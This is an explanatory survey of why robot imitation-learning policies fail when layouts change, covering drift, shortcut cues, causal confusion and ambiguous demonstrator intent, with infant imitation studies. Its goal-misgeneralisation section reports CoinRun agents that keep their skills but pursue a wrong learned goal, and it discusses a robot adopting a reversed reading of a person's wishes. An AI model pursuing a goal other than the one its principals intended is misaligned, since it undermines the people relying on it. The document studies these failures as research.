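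Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that chunking raised success from 68.9% to 89.2% on a suite of 90 LIBERO tasks, and from 28.0% to 75.2% on a task in which the robot hangs up a tool. They think chunking reduces drift mainly because the later actions in a chunk depend on an older observation, made when the robot had drifted less. A policy that chose one action at a time, using an observation several steps old, reached 94.0% on the LIBERO suite but only 51.6% on the tool task, so chunking has other benefits too.

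The stability that Zhang and colleagues assume may be uncommon. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, disturbed single actions in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank. The measurement was inconclusive in most states. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy choose new actions after the disturbance seldom reversed the growth. Chunking clearly helps, but stability explains at most part of the benefit.

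### Errors on the first step

All these guarantees apply to the conditions the demonstrator worked in. Foster and colleagues evaluate the policy in the environment that produced the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues keep the distribution of starting states fixed. Lazzati and colleagues note that older observations are more reliable only if training and test episodes start from the same distribution.

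In the table example, the policy that always outputs "right" has ε = 0, so the bound is zero. This is correct for the original table, where the policy puts the block in the tray every time. On the rearranged table, with the block at (3,1) and the tray at (3,9), its first action is wrong. Drift cannot be the cause, because the policy has not moved anything yet.

Let ε′ be the policy's error rate in the states that the demonstrator would visit in the new layout. The same derivation gives a bound of ε′T². But the derivation does not relate ε′ to ε, and in this example ε is 0 while ε′ is 1. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that if the demonstrator's states in the new environment do not overlap with those in the old one, even infinitely many demonstrations from the old one cannot determine the right actions in the new one.

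The bound does cover a moved tray if the training layouts vary and the test layout comes from the same distribution, because ε is then an average over many tray positions. Drift can still make the policy fail, as it did for Mario, but the guarantee covers the first step.

To test whether drift is making a policy fail in a new layout, a researcher can record a few demonstrations there, keep them out of training, and measure the policy's error on them. If the error is low but the policy still fails when it acts by itself, drift is the likely cause. If the error is high from the first step, something else went wrong before drift could begin.

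Success rates allow only a rough estimate, but they suggest that drift alone explains a minority of layout failures. Drift also occurs when every object is in its usual place, yet π0 failed on only about 6% of LIBERO tasks under those conditions. When positions changed in LIBERO-PRO's goal suite, it failed every time. Similarly, MAGICAL's cloned agents kept most of their score under jitter but little of it on the randomised layout. These comparisons probably understate drift's share somewhat, because a policy that is less accurate in a new layout also drifts faster there.

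### What the remedies do when the tray moves

Suppose the demonstrations on the original table include injected noise, so the block sometimes slips to (4,6) and the demonstrator slides it back down to the tray's row, y = 5. A policy trained on this data can learn to return to that row and continue to (8,5). However, the noise never moved the tray, so the data contain no example of what to do when the tray is elsewhere. On the rearranged table, the policy may still slide the block to (8,5), where the tray used to be, and its ability to recover from slips only makes it reach that wrong position more reliably.

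Chunking adds no information about the tray either. If the policy gets the direction wrong from its first observation, a chunk of six actions commits it to six wrong steps.

DAgger has the same limit when the corrections come only from the training layouts. In the Labyrinth experiments, it clearly beat plain cloning in the training mazes but only barely in unseen ones, and neither method ever reached a goal that had moved. DAgger can probably do better in unseen mazes than these results suggest, because the networks were undertrained, but the pattern fits the theory.

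These remedies help with some small layout changes. If the tray stays put and the block starts at (3,6), one unit off the demonstrated path, the policy may already have learned to recover from that state when it was trained against drift.

Corrections help with a moved tray if the demonstrator gives them in the new layout. When the policy pushes the block right from (3,1), the demonstrator answers "up", based on where the tray is now. After enough rounds, the policy should work in this layout if its observations include the tray. It may still fail in the next layout, because with only two tray positions in the data it can memorise a separate route for each. The test is also no longer zero-shot, and someone has to be available to correct the robot whenever the layout changes.

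If nobody can give corrections, the robot could at least stop before it does damage. Goel and colleagues propose a method that compares several policies that all fit the demonstrations, and halts at the first state where their actions differ. On the rearranged table, "always go right" and "go to the tray" lead to different actions before the block has moved. The method needs recordings of the states the demonstrator passes through in the new environment, but not the demonstrator's actions there.

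## Policies that rely on the wrong cue

A policy that goes wrong on its first step in a new layout is probably responding to something the demonstrator ignored, since drift cannot explain an error that early. A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the demonstrator's actions in training but does not cause them. A policy that relies on one can match every demonstrated action and still fail as soon as the cue stops predicting what the demonstrator would do.

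### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one network's input shows the road and the dashboard, while the other's shows only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many video frames, so the first network can predict it almost perfectly from the light alone. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The second network has to learn when to brake from the road, and it drives well.

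Causal confusion means mistaking a correlate of the demonstrator's action for its cause. A typical symptom is that a policy gets worse when it receives more information. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving policy that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Past positions show what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Testing on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the problem, because past positions also help predict the driver's actions there.

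To find the real cause, someone has to change one feature independently of the others. For example, if an experimenter switched the brake light on by hand, the driver would not brake. De Haan and colleagues built a method on this idea:

1. Describe each observation by n separate features. Each one may or may not be a cause of the action, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.
2. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random set of features each time, so that it learns to act on any subset.
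3. Run the network in the environment with different features hidden, and record the total reward of each episode. Alternatively, ask the demonstrator for the right action in states where the subsets lead to different actions.
4. Estimate from these results how much each feature helps or harms, and keep the best set.

The copycat problem appears in step 3 because the previous action is now the policy's own, and repeating it no longer works. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action as a feature in two control tasks, and their method found the true causes after tens of episodes. On two of three Atari games, it performed as well as it would have without the added cue. However, the researchers chose the wrong cue and added it themselves. The method also needs features that separate causes from irrelevant details, and either a reward or a demonstrator who can answer questions. Plain imitation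 has no reward and no such demonstrator.

Extra inputs can still worsen performance in current systems. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a small network learned from human corrections to adjust the actions of π0.5 as it placed a thermal pad in simulation. This raised the success rate from 57.5% to 95%. When the small network also received the action that π0.5 proposed, the success rate fell to 40%, lower than with no corrections. Guo and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion, but their proof identifies a slightly different problem, which is that the extra input makes the network learn the whole action, rather than a small adjustment, from a few corrections. They add that each known case of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix.

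### Why the loss cannot choose

Let u be the feature that guides the demonstrator and v an irrelevant one. Suppose that v determines u throughout the training data, so that u = h(v) for some function h. For any policy f that acts on u, there is another policy that acts only on v:

g(v) = f(h(v))

The two policies differ only where u ≠ h(v), and the training data contain no such case. They therefore give every recorded action the same probability and have the same loss. Adding any number of demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

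A tray that never moves is the extreme case, because the policy can move the block to it without using any cue to its position. On the example table, a policy that always moves the block to (8,5) fits the demonstration as well as one that finds the tray. With the block at (3,1) and the tray at (3,9), the first policy slides the block 5 units right and 4 up, leaving it 6.4 units from the tray.

### Six cubes that did not matter

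Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, tested how much a policy depends on objects irrelevant to the task. They trained ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), a common imitation policy, in a simulation where one robot arm picks up a red cube and passes it to another arm. The red cube started anywhere in a 20 cm square, but the colours and positions of six other cubes never changed. After training, Chen and colleagues removed those six cubes.

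ACT's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. It still touched the red cube in 87% of episodes but lifted it in only 54%. It had therefore learned to locate the target, which was necessary because the target moved in training. The rest of its behaviour, however, depended partly on the irrelevant cubes.

Their remedy, Causal-ACT, adapts de Haan and colleagues' method to ordinary image features, which need not separate causes from irrelevant details. They compared it with training ACT on more varied demonstrations:

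| Method | Success with the six cubes removed |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT, always six cubes, varied colours and positions | 34% |
| ACT, one to six cubes, varied colours and positions | 91% |
| Causal-ACT | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, features chosen at random | 48% |

Hiding features at random accounts for about 40% of Causal-ACT's gain. The rest comes from searching for the best set of features, which requires a reward for each trial run. Varying the number of cubes in the demonstrations worked even better, although no demonstration had an empty table. Varying only the cubes' colours and positions helped little, so the choice of what to vary mattered.

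The results show that a policy can depend on irrelevant objects. They don't show that either remedy would help if the target moved somewhere new, because the correct movement stayed the same in this experiment.

### How datasets create shortcuts

A dataset with many scenes should make such accidents rarer, but this depends on how the scenes are distributed across it. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many research groups recorded separately. The scenes and camera angles vary little within each group's recordings and overlap little between groups. A policy can therefore use the background to recognise which recordings a scene resembles, and do what the robot usually did in those recordings. When Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection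 to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a coke can, a task from a different group's recordings.

They measured the strength of such links with mutual information, I(u,v), which is how many bits of information v provides about u. In this case, u is a factor that matters, such as the object's position, and v is one that does not, such as the camera viewpoint. Suppose the data consist of two equally large parts with no positions or viewpoints in common, and that position and viewpoint are independent within each part. The viewpoint then reveals exactly one bit, namely which part an episode comes from. Relative to the total variety of both factors, this is:

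2 I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and C is the sum of the entropies of both factors in both parts. If each part has only one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the position perfectly. With four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints in each part, C is 8 and the ratio is 1/3. The viewpoint still identifies which part an episode comes from, but knowing the part leaves more uncertainty about the position. Overlap between the parts weakens the link more than variety within each part does. If either factor has the same distribution in both parts, the link disappears.

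More variety can even do harm. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own. A small VLA's success rate on new combinations of viewpoint and position fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a task.

### When the instruction is the cue

A policy can make this mistake even when a written instruction names the object that matters. If the salad dressing always stands in the same place, the policy can learn to treat "pick up the salad dressing" as a cue for that place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six VLAs. When the target and another object swapped places, five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the target's old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

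The next test kept the scene unchanged but used an instruction that named a different object in it. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, still moved to where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, moved to where the newly named object had been in training. These models used the instruction, but only to recall a location from training.

π0.5 had not simply lost the ability to find the object. Its attention, the weighting that determines which parts of the input influence each other, linked the object's name to the object's new position. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the action. One goes through the image, where the name is matched to an object, and the other goes directly from the instruction to the action. By a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes.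 It never did so with the image route blocked, but did so 64 times with the direct route blocked. In familiar scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (199 of 200), so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict.

They used this to correct the model without retraining it. At each step of action generation, they strengthened the effect of the image route and removed the effect of the direct route. On the suite where the robot picks up a named object, success with swapped positions rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. In a separate test, success rose from 47.5% to 85% for targets moved less than 20 cm, but only from 6% to 13% for those moved more than 30 cm. The correction lowered success on LIBERO-Plus's layout tasks from 85.8% to 82.5%. It can only help if the model has already located the object, which π0 generally had not.

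### Removing absolute positions

Another approach is to discourage the network from storing where things are in the image, so that it has to use distances and directions between them. Yin, Gao and Chen (2022), in *Spatial Generalization of Visual Imitation Learning with Position-Invariant Regularization*, do this during behavioural cloning. They first compute which places in the image most influence the policy's choice, which usually turn out to be objects. A second network, the discriminator, receives the coordinates of such a place and the policy's internal features, and has to decide whether both come from the same image. The policy's loss is the usual cloning loss plus a penalty for making this easy:

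L = −log π(a | f) + λ log D(p, f)

Here f is the policy's features, p is the coordinates, D is the discriminator's estimate that f and p belong together, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

In five tasks adapted from MAGICAL, average success rose from 21% with plain cloning to 67%. Training on randomly cropped images, the best of six other remedies, reached 43%. The gain was smaller in eight arcade games, where the average score was 0.59, versus 0.52 for cropping. A real robot arm's success rate rose from 35% to 55%, and from 10% to 45% with three irrelevant objects on the table, but each of these four rates comes from only 20 trials.

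These figures are not comparable with MAGICAL's original scores, because Yin and colleagues randomised the starting positions in their 50 to 100 demonstrations per task. They found the original single arrangement too restrictive, and the formula helps explain why. If the tray is always in the same place, its coordinates are the same in every image, so the discriminator cannot use them to tell images apart and the penalty has no effect. The method helps a policy make better use of varied layouts, but the demonstrations still have to include them.

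### Measuring from the gripper or the object

Removing absolute positions from a policy's inputs and actions also stops it from relying on them. MAGICAL's agent-centred view worked partly for this reason. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar idea on real robots with π0. Robot policies usually receive the arm's position as well as camera images. The researchers trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then tested it at 72 and 90 cm. It failed all 60 trials. When they altered the arm's reported height to match the training height, it succeeded in all 60. This direct intervention on the suspected cue leaves little doubt that the policy relied on the reported height.

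They then removed the arm's position from the input, made the policy output movements relative to the gripper, and added wide-angle cameras to the gripper. Across their real-robot tasks, average success rose from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% when objects or arms moved sideways. Relative movements were essential, since policies without the position input that output joint angles or absolute positions never succeeded in new layouts.

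The new heights were easier because the whole scene moved together, so the gripper's cameras captured almost the same images as in training. When only the pen holder moved, its position relative to the pen changed. The overhead camera also gave the policy misleading cues. When the holder was 20 cm from its usual place, the policy never succeeded with that camera but succeeded 80% of the time without it.

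A camera on the gripper also has drawbacks. The policy may need more training to handle a new background, and the target may be out of view. In *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026), a policy with a wrist camera often reached for the largest or most distinctive object in a cluttered scene, then lost sight of the target and could not recover.

Gripper-centred coordinates also do not make all layouts alike. *Learning from 10 Demos* (2024) notes that the demonstrations must still cover all the positions objects can take relative to the robot. On the example table, when the gripper holds the block, the tray is 6 units to its right in the demonstration but 8 units above it in the new layout. A policy trained only with the tray to the right may fail in the new layout.

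*Learning from 10 Demos* instead attaches the coordinates to the object and points one axis at the tool's starting position. With the tray as the origin and the axis pointing at the block, the block starts 6 units out in the demonstration and 8 units out in the new layout. In both cases, the correct action is to move towards the origin, so the policy only has to extend a familiar movement by two units. The system must be able to find the tray, and someone must have chosen the tray as the object to measure from, which is already a small assumption about the demonstrator's intent. The coordinates also do not show whether a wall now stands between the block and the tray.

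### Breaking correlations on purpose

When two features are correlated in the training data, the most direct remedy is to record demonstrations that break the correlation. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two real-world tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often performed the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the policy stopped confusing the tasks, even though each original task was still filmed from only one viewpoint.

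Artificial images also helped. Success reached 55% when a generative model redrew each recording from the other viewpoint. On the real robot, swapping objects between images reduced a score for following the wrong cue from 0.8 to 0.25, but Xing and colleagues did not report how often the robot then completed the task. None of these changes teaches the policy to reach a new place, because the recorded movements stay the same.

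Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state to find out which features the demonstrator ignores, then hide those features from the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a feature that influences the demonstrator's actions. The method doesn't require a reward or questions to the demonstrator, but they tested it only on two simple control problems.

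To teach a policy to handle moved objects, the data must pair the same instruction with different correct movements. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) make such examples from existing LIBERO demonstrations by mirroring or shifting the scene, transforming the robot's path in the same way, replaying it and keeping the successful runs. They also train on each original and its altered version together. This raised π0.5's average success with swapped positions from 36% to 59%. For a real robot arm, they instead recorded demonstrations in different layouts. With 400 demonstrations in total, the arm succeeded in 35 of 40 trials at positions absent from training, compared with 3 of 40 after ordinary training.

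Their first attempt mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the image. The policy could not distinguish the mirrored scenes from the originals, and its success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Left-right mirroring or an additional shift solved this. Because the new examples are transformed copies of old movements, they do not help if the layout requires a different kind of movement, such as lifting the block over a tray's new rim.

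## One layout leaves the intent undetermined

A learner could avoid both drift and shortcut cues and still do the wrong thing on the rearranged table. Inferring the demonstrator's intent instead of copying actions does not remove this risk. Demonstrations that all share one layout fit several intents equally well, so even a perfect learner cannot tell from them alone which intent is right.

### Three readings of one demonstration

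In the demonstration, the person slides the block from (2,5) six units right, into the tray at (8,5). The person's intent could have been "move it six right", "put it at (8,5)" or "put it in the tray". All three intents fit the demonstration. On the rearranged table, with the block at (3,1) and the tray at (3,9), the block would end up at (9,1), (8,5) and (3,9) respectively.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an ideal learner should assign to each reading r after seeing a demonstration d:

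P(r | d) = P(d | r) P(r) / Σ P(d | r′) P(r′)

P(r) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to the reading before seeing the demonstration. P(d | r) is the likelihood, the probability that the block would end up where it did if the reading were correct. The sum runs over all the readings the learner considers.

Suppose the priors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The original demonstration has likelihood 1 under every reading, so the sum is 1 and the probabilities stay at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, however often the person repeats the demonstration.

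The person gives a second demonstration, with the block at (4,7) and the tray at (6,2), and again puts the block in the tray. "Move it six right" predicted (10,7) and "put it at (8,5)" predicted (8,5). The learner gives each of these readings a likelihood of 0.01, in case the person slipped, and gives "put it in the tray" a likelihood of 1. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior and adding the results gives 0.002 + 0.003 + 0.5 = 0.505, so the probability of the tray reading rises to 0.5 / 0.505, or about 0.99.

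| Reading | Block's end position on the rearranged table | After one demonstration | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move it six right | (9,1) | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Put it at (8,5) | (8,5) | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Put it in the tray | (3,9) | 0.5 | 0.990 |

The second demonstration is so informative because the readings predict different actions for it. If the person had instead moved the block and the tray one unit left, to (1,5) and (7,5), sliding the block six units right would still have put it in the tray. The learner could then have ruled out only "put it at (8,5)", and the tray reading would have reached just 0.71.

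Other readings also fit both demonstrations. If the tray is the largest flat surface on the table each time, "put it on the largest flat surface" predicts the same outcomes as "put it in the tray". Suppose the learner splits the prior of 0.5 between them, with 0.4 for the tray and 0.1 for the largest surface. After both demonstrations, their probabilities are about 0.79 and 0.20, still a ratio of four to one. Moving the tray will never change that ratio. To distinguish the two readings, the person has to put a larger flat surface on the table, such as a chopping board, and still use the tray.

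### Agents that ran past the coin

The same ambiguity affects agents that learn from a reward and never see a demonstration. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers placed the coin at random positions. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

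Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

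Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different wrong goals. The actor, which chooses the actions, had learned to move right, while the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a coin made no noticeable difference to it. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

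Sometimes it is unclear which goal would count as correct. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, just as nothing in the two table demonstrations indicates whether the demonstrator meant the tray or the largest flat surface.

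A little variety in the training levels can be enough to correct the agent's goal. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also handle coins elsewhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. An ideal Bayesian learner would have dropped "go to the corner" after a few mazes. The agent may have kept it because heading for the corner still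 brought it close to the cheese, so the wrong goal lost it little reward. Real networks may therefore need much more variety than the calculation for the table suggests.

Langosco and colleagues also used a small grid world to show how to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. From an agent's path, they calculated the probability that it was heading for some goal square rather than following an arbitrary rule with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that walked efficiently to the goal's old position, but only about 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck after its starting point moved. The calculation distinguishes failures that a success rate counts as the same, but it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

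### Telling goals from mistakes

The calculation for the table assumed that the person is good at the task and rarely slips. If a demonstrator always acts optimally, a learner who watches them in enough different environments could in principle work out the goal, apart from changes to the reward that leave the best behaviour the same. But people make mistakes, often systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, but the same behaviour fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

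Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can never determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The person's policy is π = p(R). The learner has to infer R from π, and Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that it knows what the person would do in every possible state.

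Even then, every reward function R remains possible, because some planner ignores R and always produces π. Whatever the robot does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour would make it lose at least half as much as it could in the worst possible case.

The usual way out of such problems is Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Several absurd explanations do well on this measure. In the table example, they include the following:

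- The person wants nothing and simply moves this way.
- The person wants to make exactly the movements they make, and so makes them.
- The person wants to keep the block out of the tray, but always chooses the action that serves this goal worst.

Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The first two explanations add only a few lines to that shortest program, so they are close to the minimum length. The third reverses both the goal and the planner of the sensible explanation, which adds almost nothing to its length. It is also the most dangerous, because a competent robot that adopted the reversed goal would keep the block away from the tray. All three predict the person's behaviour in every layout, so more varied demonstrations cannot rule them out.

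Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods such as chocolate and wine. A sensible explanation has to treat this as a bias and specify its strength for each product. This argument is much weaker than the proof, as they partly acknowledge by calling it a conjecture. If people do act by pursuing goals imperfectly, a description of those goals and imperfections could be long and still be the shortest way to reproduce their behaviour.

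Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. One could "explain" any series of events with a law that lists them, yet preferring simple laws has served physicists well. However, a physicist who only wants to predict events can often do so without knowing which of two equivalent explanations is true. A robot has to distinguish goals from mistakes correctly, because it will pursue the goals and should avoid the mistakes. Neither objection rules out the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as the sensible one even if the sensible one is the simplest of all.

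The practical response is to add assumptions. Shah and colleagues accept the impossibility result but assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some tasks. They then trained a neural network to learn how simulated demonstrators plan, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, and used it to infer their rewards in small navigation tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases.

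For sliding a block into a tray, it is probably enough to assume that the person is mostly competent, which rules out the reversed explanation. The problem is more serious for the details of a demonstration. If the person slides the block along a curve, the robot cannot tell whether they are avoiding a fragile spot on the table or just moving that way out of habit.

### What infants copy

People constantly infer each other's goals from very little evidence, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation. Experiments with infants show that these inferences begin early, although the results are less clear than popular accounts suggest.

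In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five unfamiliar toys, including a dumbbell that can be pulled apart and a box with a button to press with a stick. One group of ten saw an adult perform the intended action with each toy. Another group saw the adult try and fail three times, for example when a hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell. One control group saw no demonstration, and the other saw an adult handle the toys in some other way. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

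Children who had seen only failures performed an average of 4.00 of the five intended actions, compared with 3.80 for those who had seen successes. The two control groups averaged 1.20 and 1.00. Behavioural cloning on the failed attempts would at best have reproduced the slips, whereas the children who saw those attempts produced a result they had never seen, mostly without trial and error.

In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a mechanical device try to pull the dumbbell apart and slip off. Of those who watched the person, 60% pulled it apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. The movements were closely matched, so the children's assumptions about people probably made the difference. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* notes that some researchers think this kind of test measures an understanding of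 desires instead of intentions. The distinction hardly matters for a robot that only needs to know what result to produce.

Meltzoff's children used the same toys they had seen in the demonstration. Barnat, Klein and Meltzoff (1996), in *Deferred Imitation Across Changes in Context and Object*, changed both the toys and the setting. They showed 14-month-olds three actions with small, brightly painted toys inside an orange polka-dot tent, then gave them larger, plain versions in an ordinary room ten minutes later. These infants performed 1.42 of the three actions on average, compared with 2.58 for infants whose room and toys stayed the same and 0.33 for infants who had seen no demonstration. The changes therefore roughly halved the demonstration's effect. Since they mainly affected appearance and size, the experiment provides little evidence about layout.

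Liszkai-Peres, Kampis and Király (2022), in *3-4-year-old children's memory flexibility allows adaptation to an altered context*, tested something closer to a layout change. They placed an object either within a child's reach or too far away to get without a tool. In the first session, the children used the tool only when the object was out of reach, which suggests that they understood what the tool was for.

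The most famous experiment of this kind tested whether infants take the demonstrator's circumstances into account. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were either free or holding a blanket around herself. The infants were tested a week later. According to HealthDay's *Babies know when to use their heads*, 69% of those who had seen her with free hands used their heads, compared with only 21% of those who had seen her with her hands occupied.

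In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király explain that infants copy an unfamiliar method only if it seems the most rational way to reach the goal under the circumstances. An adult who used her head when her hands were free must have had some reason to, whereas an adult holding a blanket had little choice. If this is correct, infants use the demonstrator's constraints to separate what she wanted from how she happened to do it.

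Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) repeated the test with 63 infants. In a laboratory, 50% of the infants copied the head action, as did 42.4% in familiar surroundings, compared with 4.9% who did it without a demonstration. The infants remembered and imitated the action, but Heimann and colleagues found no evidence that they reasoned about the adult's hands. In another replication, described in a Max-Planck-Gesellschaft press release, researchers attributed the original difference to a distraction during the experiment. The 2002 result therefore weakly supports the idea that infants infer intent from the demonstrator's constraints.

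Older children also copy steps that serve no purpose. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed 3- to 4-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle-box with a tool. Some of the demonstrated actions did nothing, but observers couldn't tell which ones when the box was opaque. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless actions, while the children kept copying them.

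Even Meltzoff's experiment contains a hint of this. In the control group that saw an adult handle the toys without obvious purpose, nine of the ten children copied at least one of the adult's actions. Perhaps children assume that an adult who deliberately shows them something means every step. That would often be sensible, for instance when they learn table manners, where the movements themselves are the point. Whatever the reason, children do not simply extract a goal and discard the rest of the demonstration, so a robot that did so would learn differently from children.

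### Where the missing information can come from

Toyer and colleagues designed MAGICAL expecting that agents would need more information about the demonstrator's goal than demonstrations of one task contain. The most obvious source is demonstrations in other layouts. These work best if the demonstrator chooses layouts where the plausible readings of the goal imply different actions, as with the chopping board next to the tray. A demonstrator who does not know which wrong readings the robot might learn can easily record demonstrations in dozens of layouts that all leave the same two readings open.

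Prior knowledge can make up for a lack of variety. If other tasks have taught the learner that people usually put things in trays and seldom care about exact coordinates, it might start with a prior of 0.98 for the tray reading, and one demonstration would be enough. But the prior could also override an unusual wish. Toyer and colleagues mention an owner who deliberately washes a purple cravat separately from white breeches. Knowing how most people do laundry may help the robot understand this, but a robot that relies too heavily on what is usual could mistake it for an accident.

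A short instruction such as "Put it in the tray" rules out all the other interpretations of the demonstration, provided the policy links the word "tray" to the tray in front of it. It would not help the VLAs that used an object's name as a cue for its old location.

Words and demonstrations can also complement each other. *Language-guided Task Adaptation for Imitation Learning* (Goyal, Mooney and Niekum, 2023) gives an agent a demonstration of one task and a sentence describing how the new task differs. For example, the demonstration ends on one side of a table and the sentence is "Go to the opposite side of the wide table," so the agent needs both to determine the goal. One of the paper's two methods predicts the new goal position from the old one and the sentence, and rewards the agent for getting closer to it. To learn this, the system needed thousands of paired tasks with descriptions,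 and a list of the objects and their positions, which a robot would first have to extract from its camera images.

Demonstrators can also show what they want before they show how to get it. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, an adult showed 16-month-olds how to fetch a toy car with a rake. For some infants, she first reached for the car and said she couldn't get it. According to the editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, these infants were more likely to learn to use the tool than those who saw only the plain demonstration. A person teaching a robot could similarly reach for the tray before sliding the block.

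Finally, the robot can work out where each reading would put the block on the rearranged table and, if the locations differ, ask the person whether the block should go in the tray. If the person answers correctly 99% of the time, a "yes" raises the probability of the tray reading from 0.5 to 0.99, as much as the second demonstration did, and nobody has to rearrange the table. But the robot can only ask about differences between the readings it considers. If "put it on the largest flat surface" is not among them, the robot has no reason to ask about the chopping board.

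## Intent as a reward function

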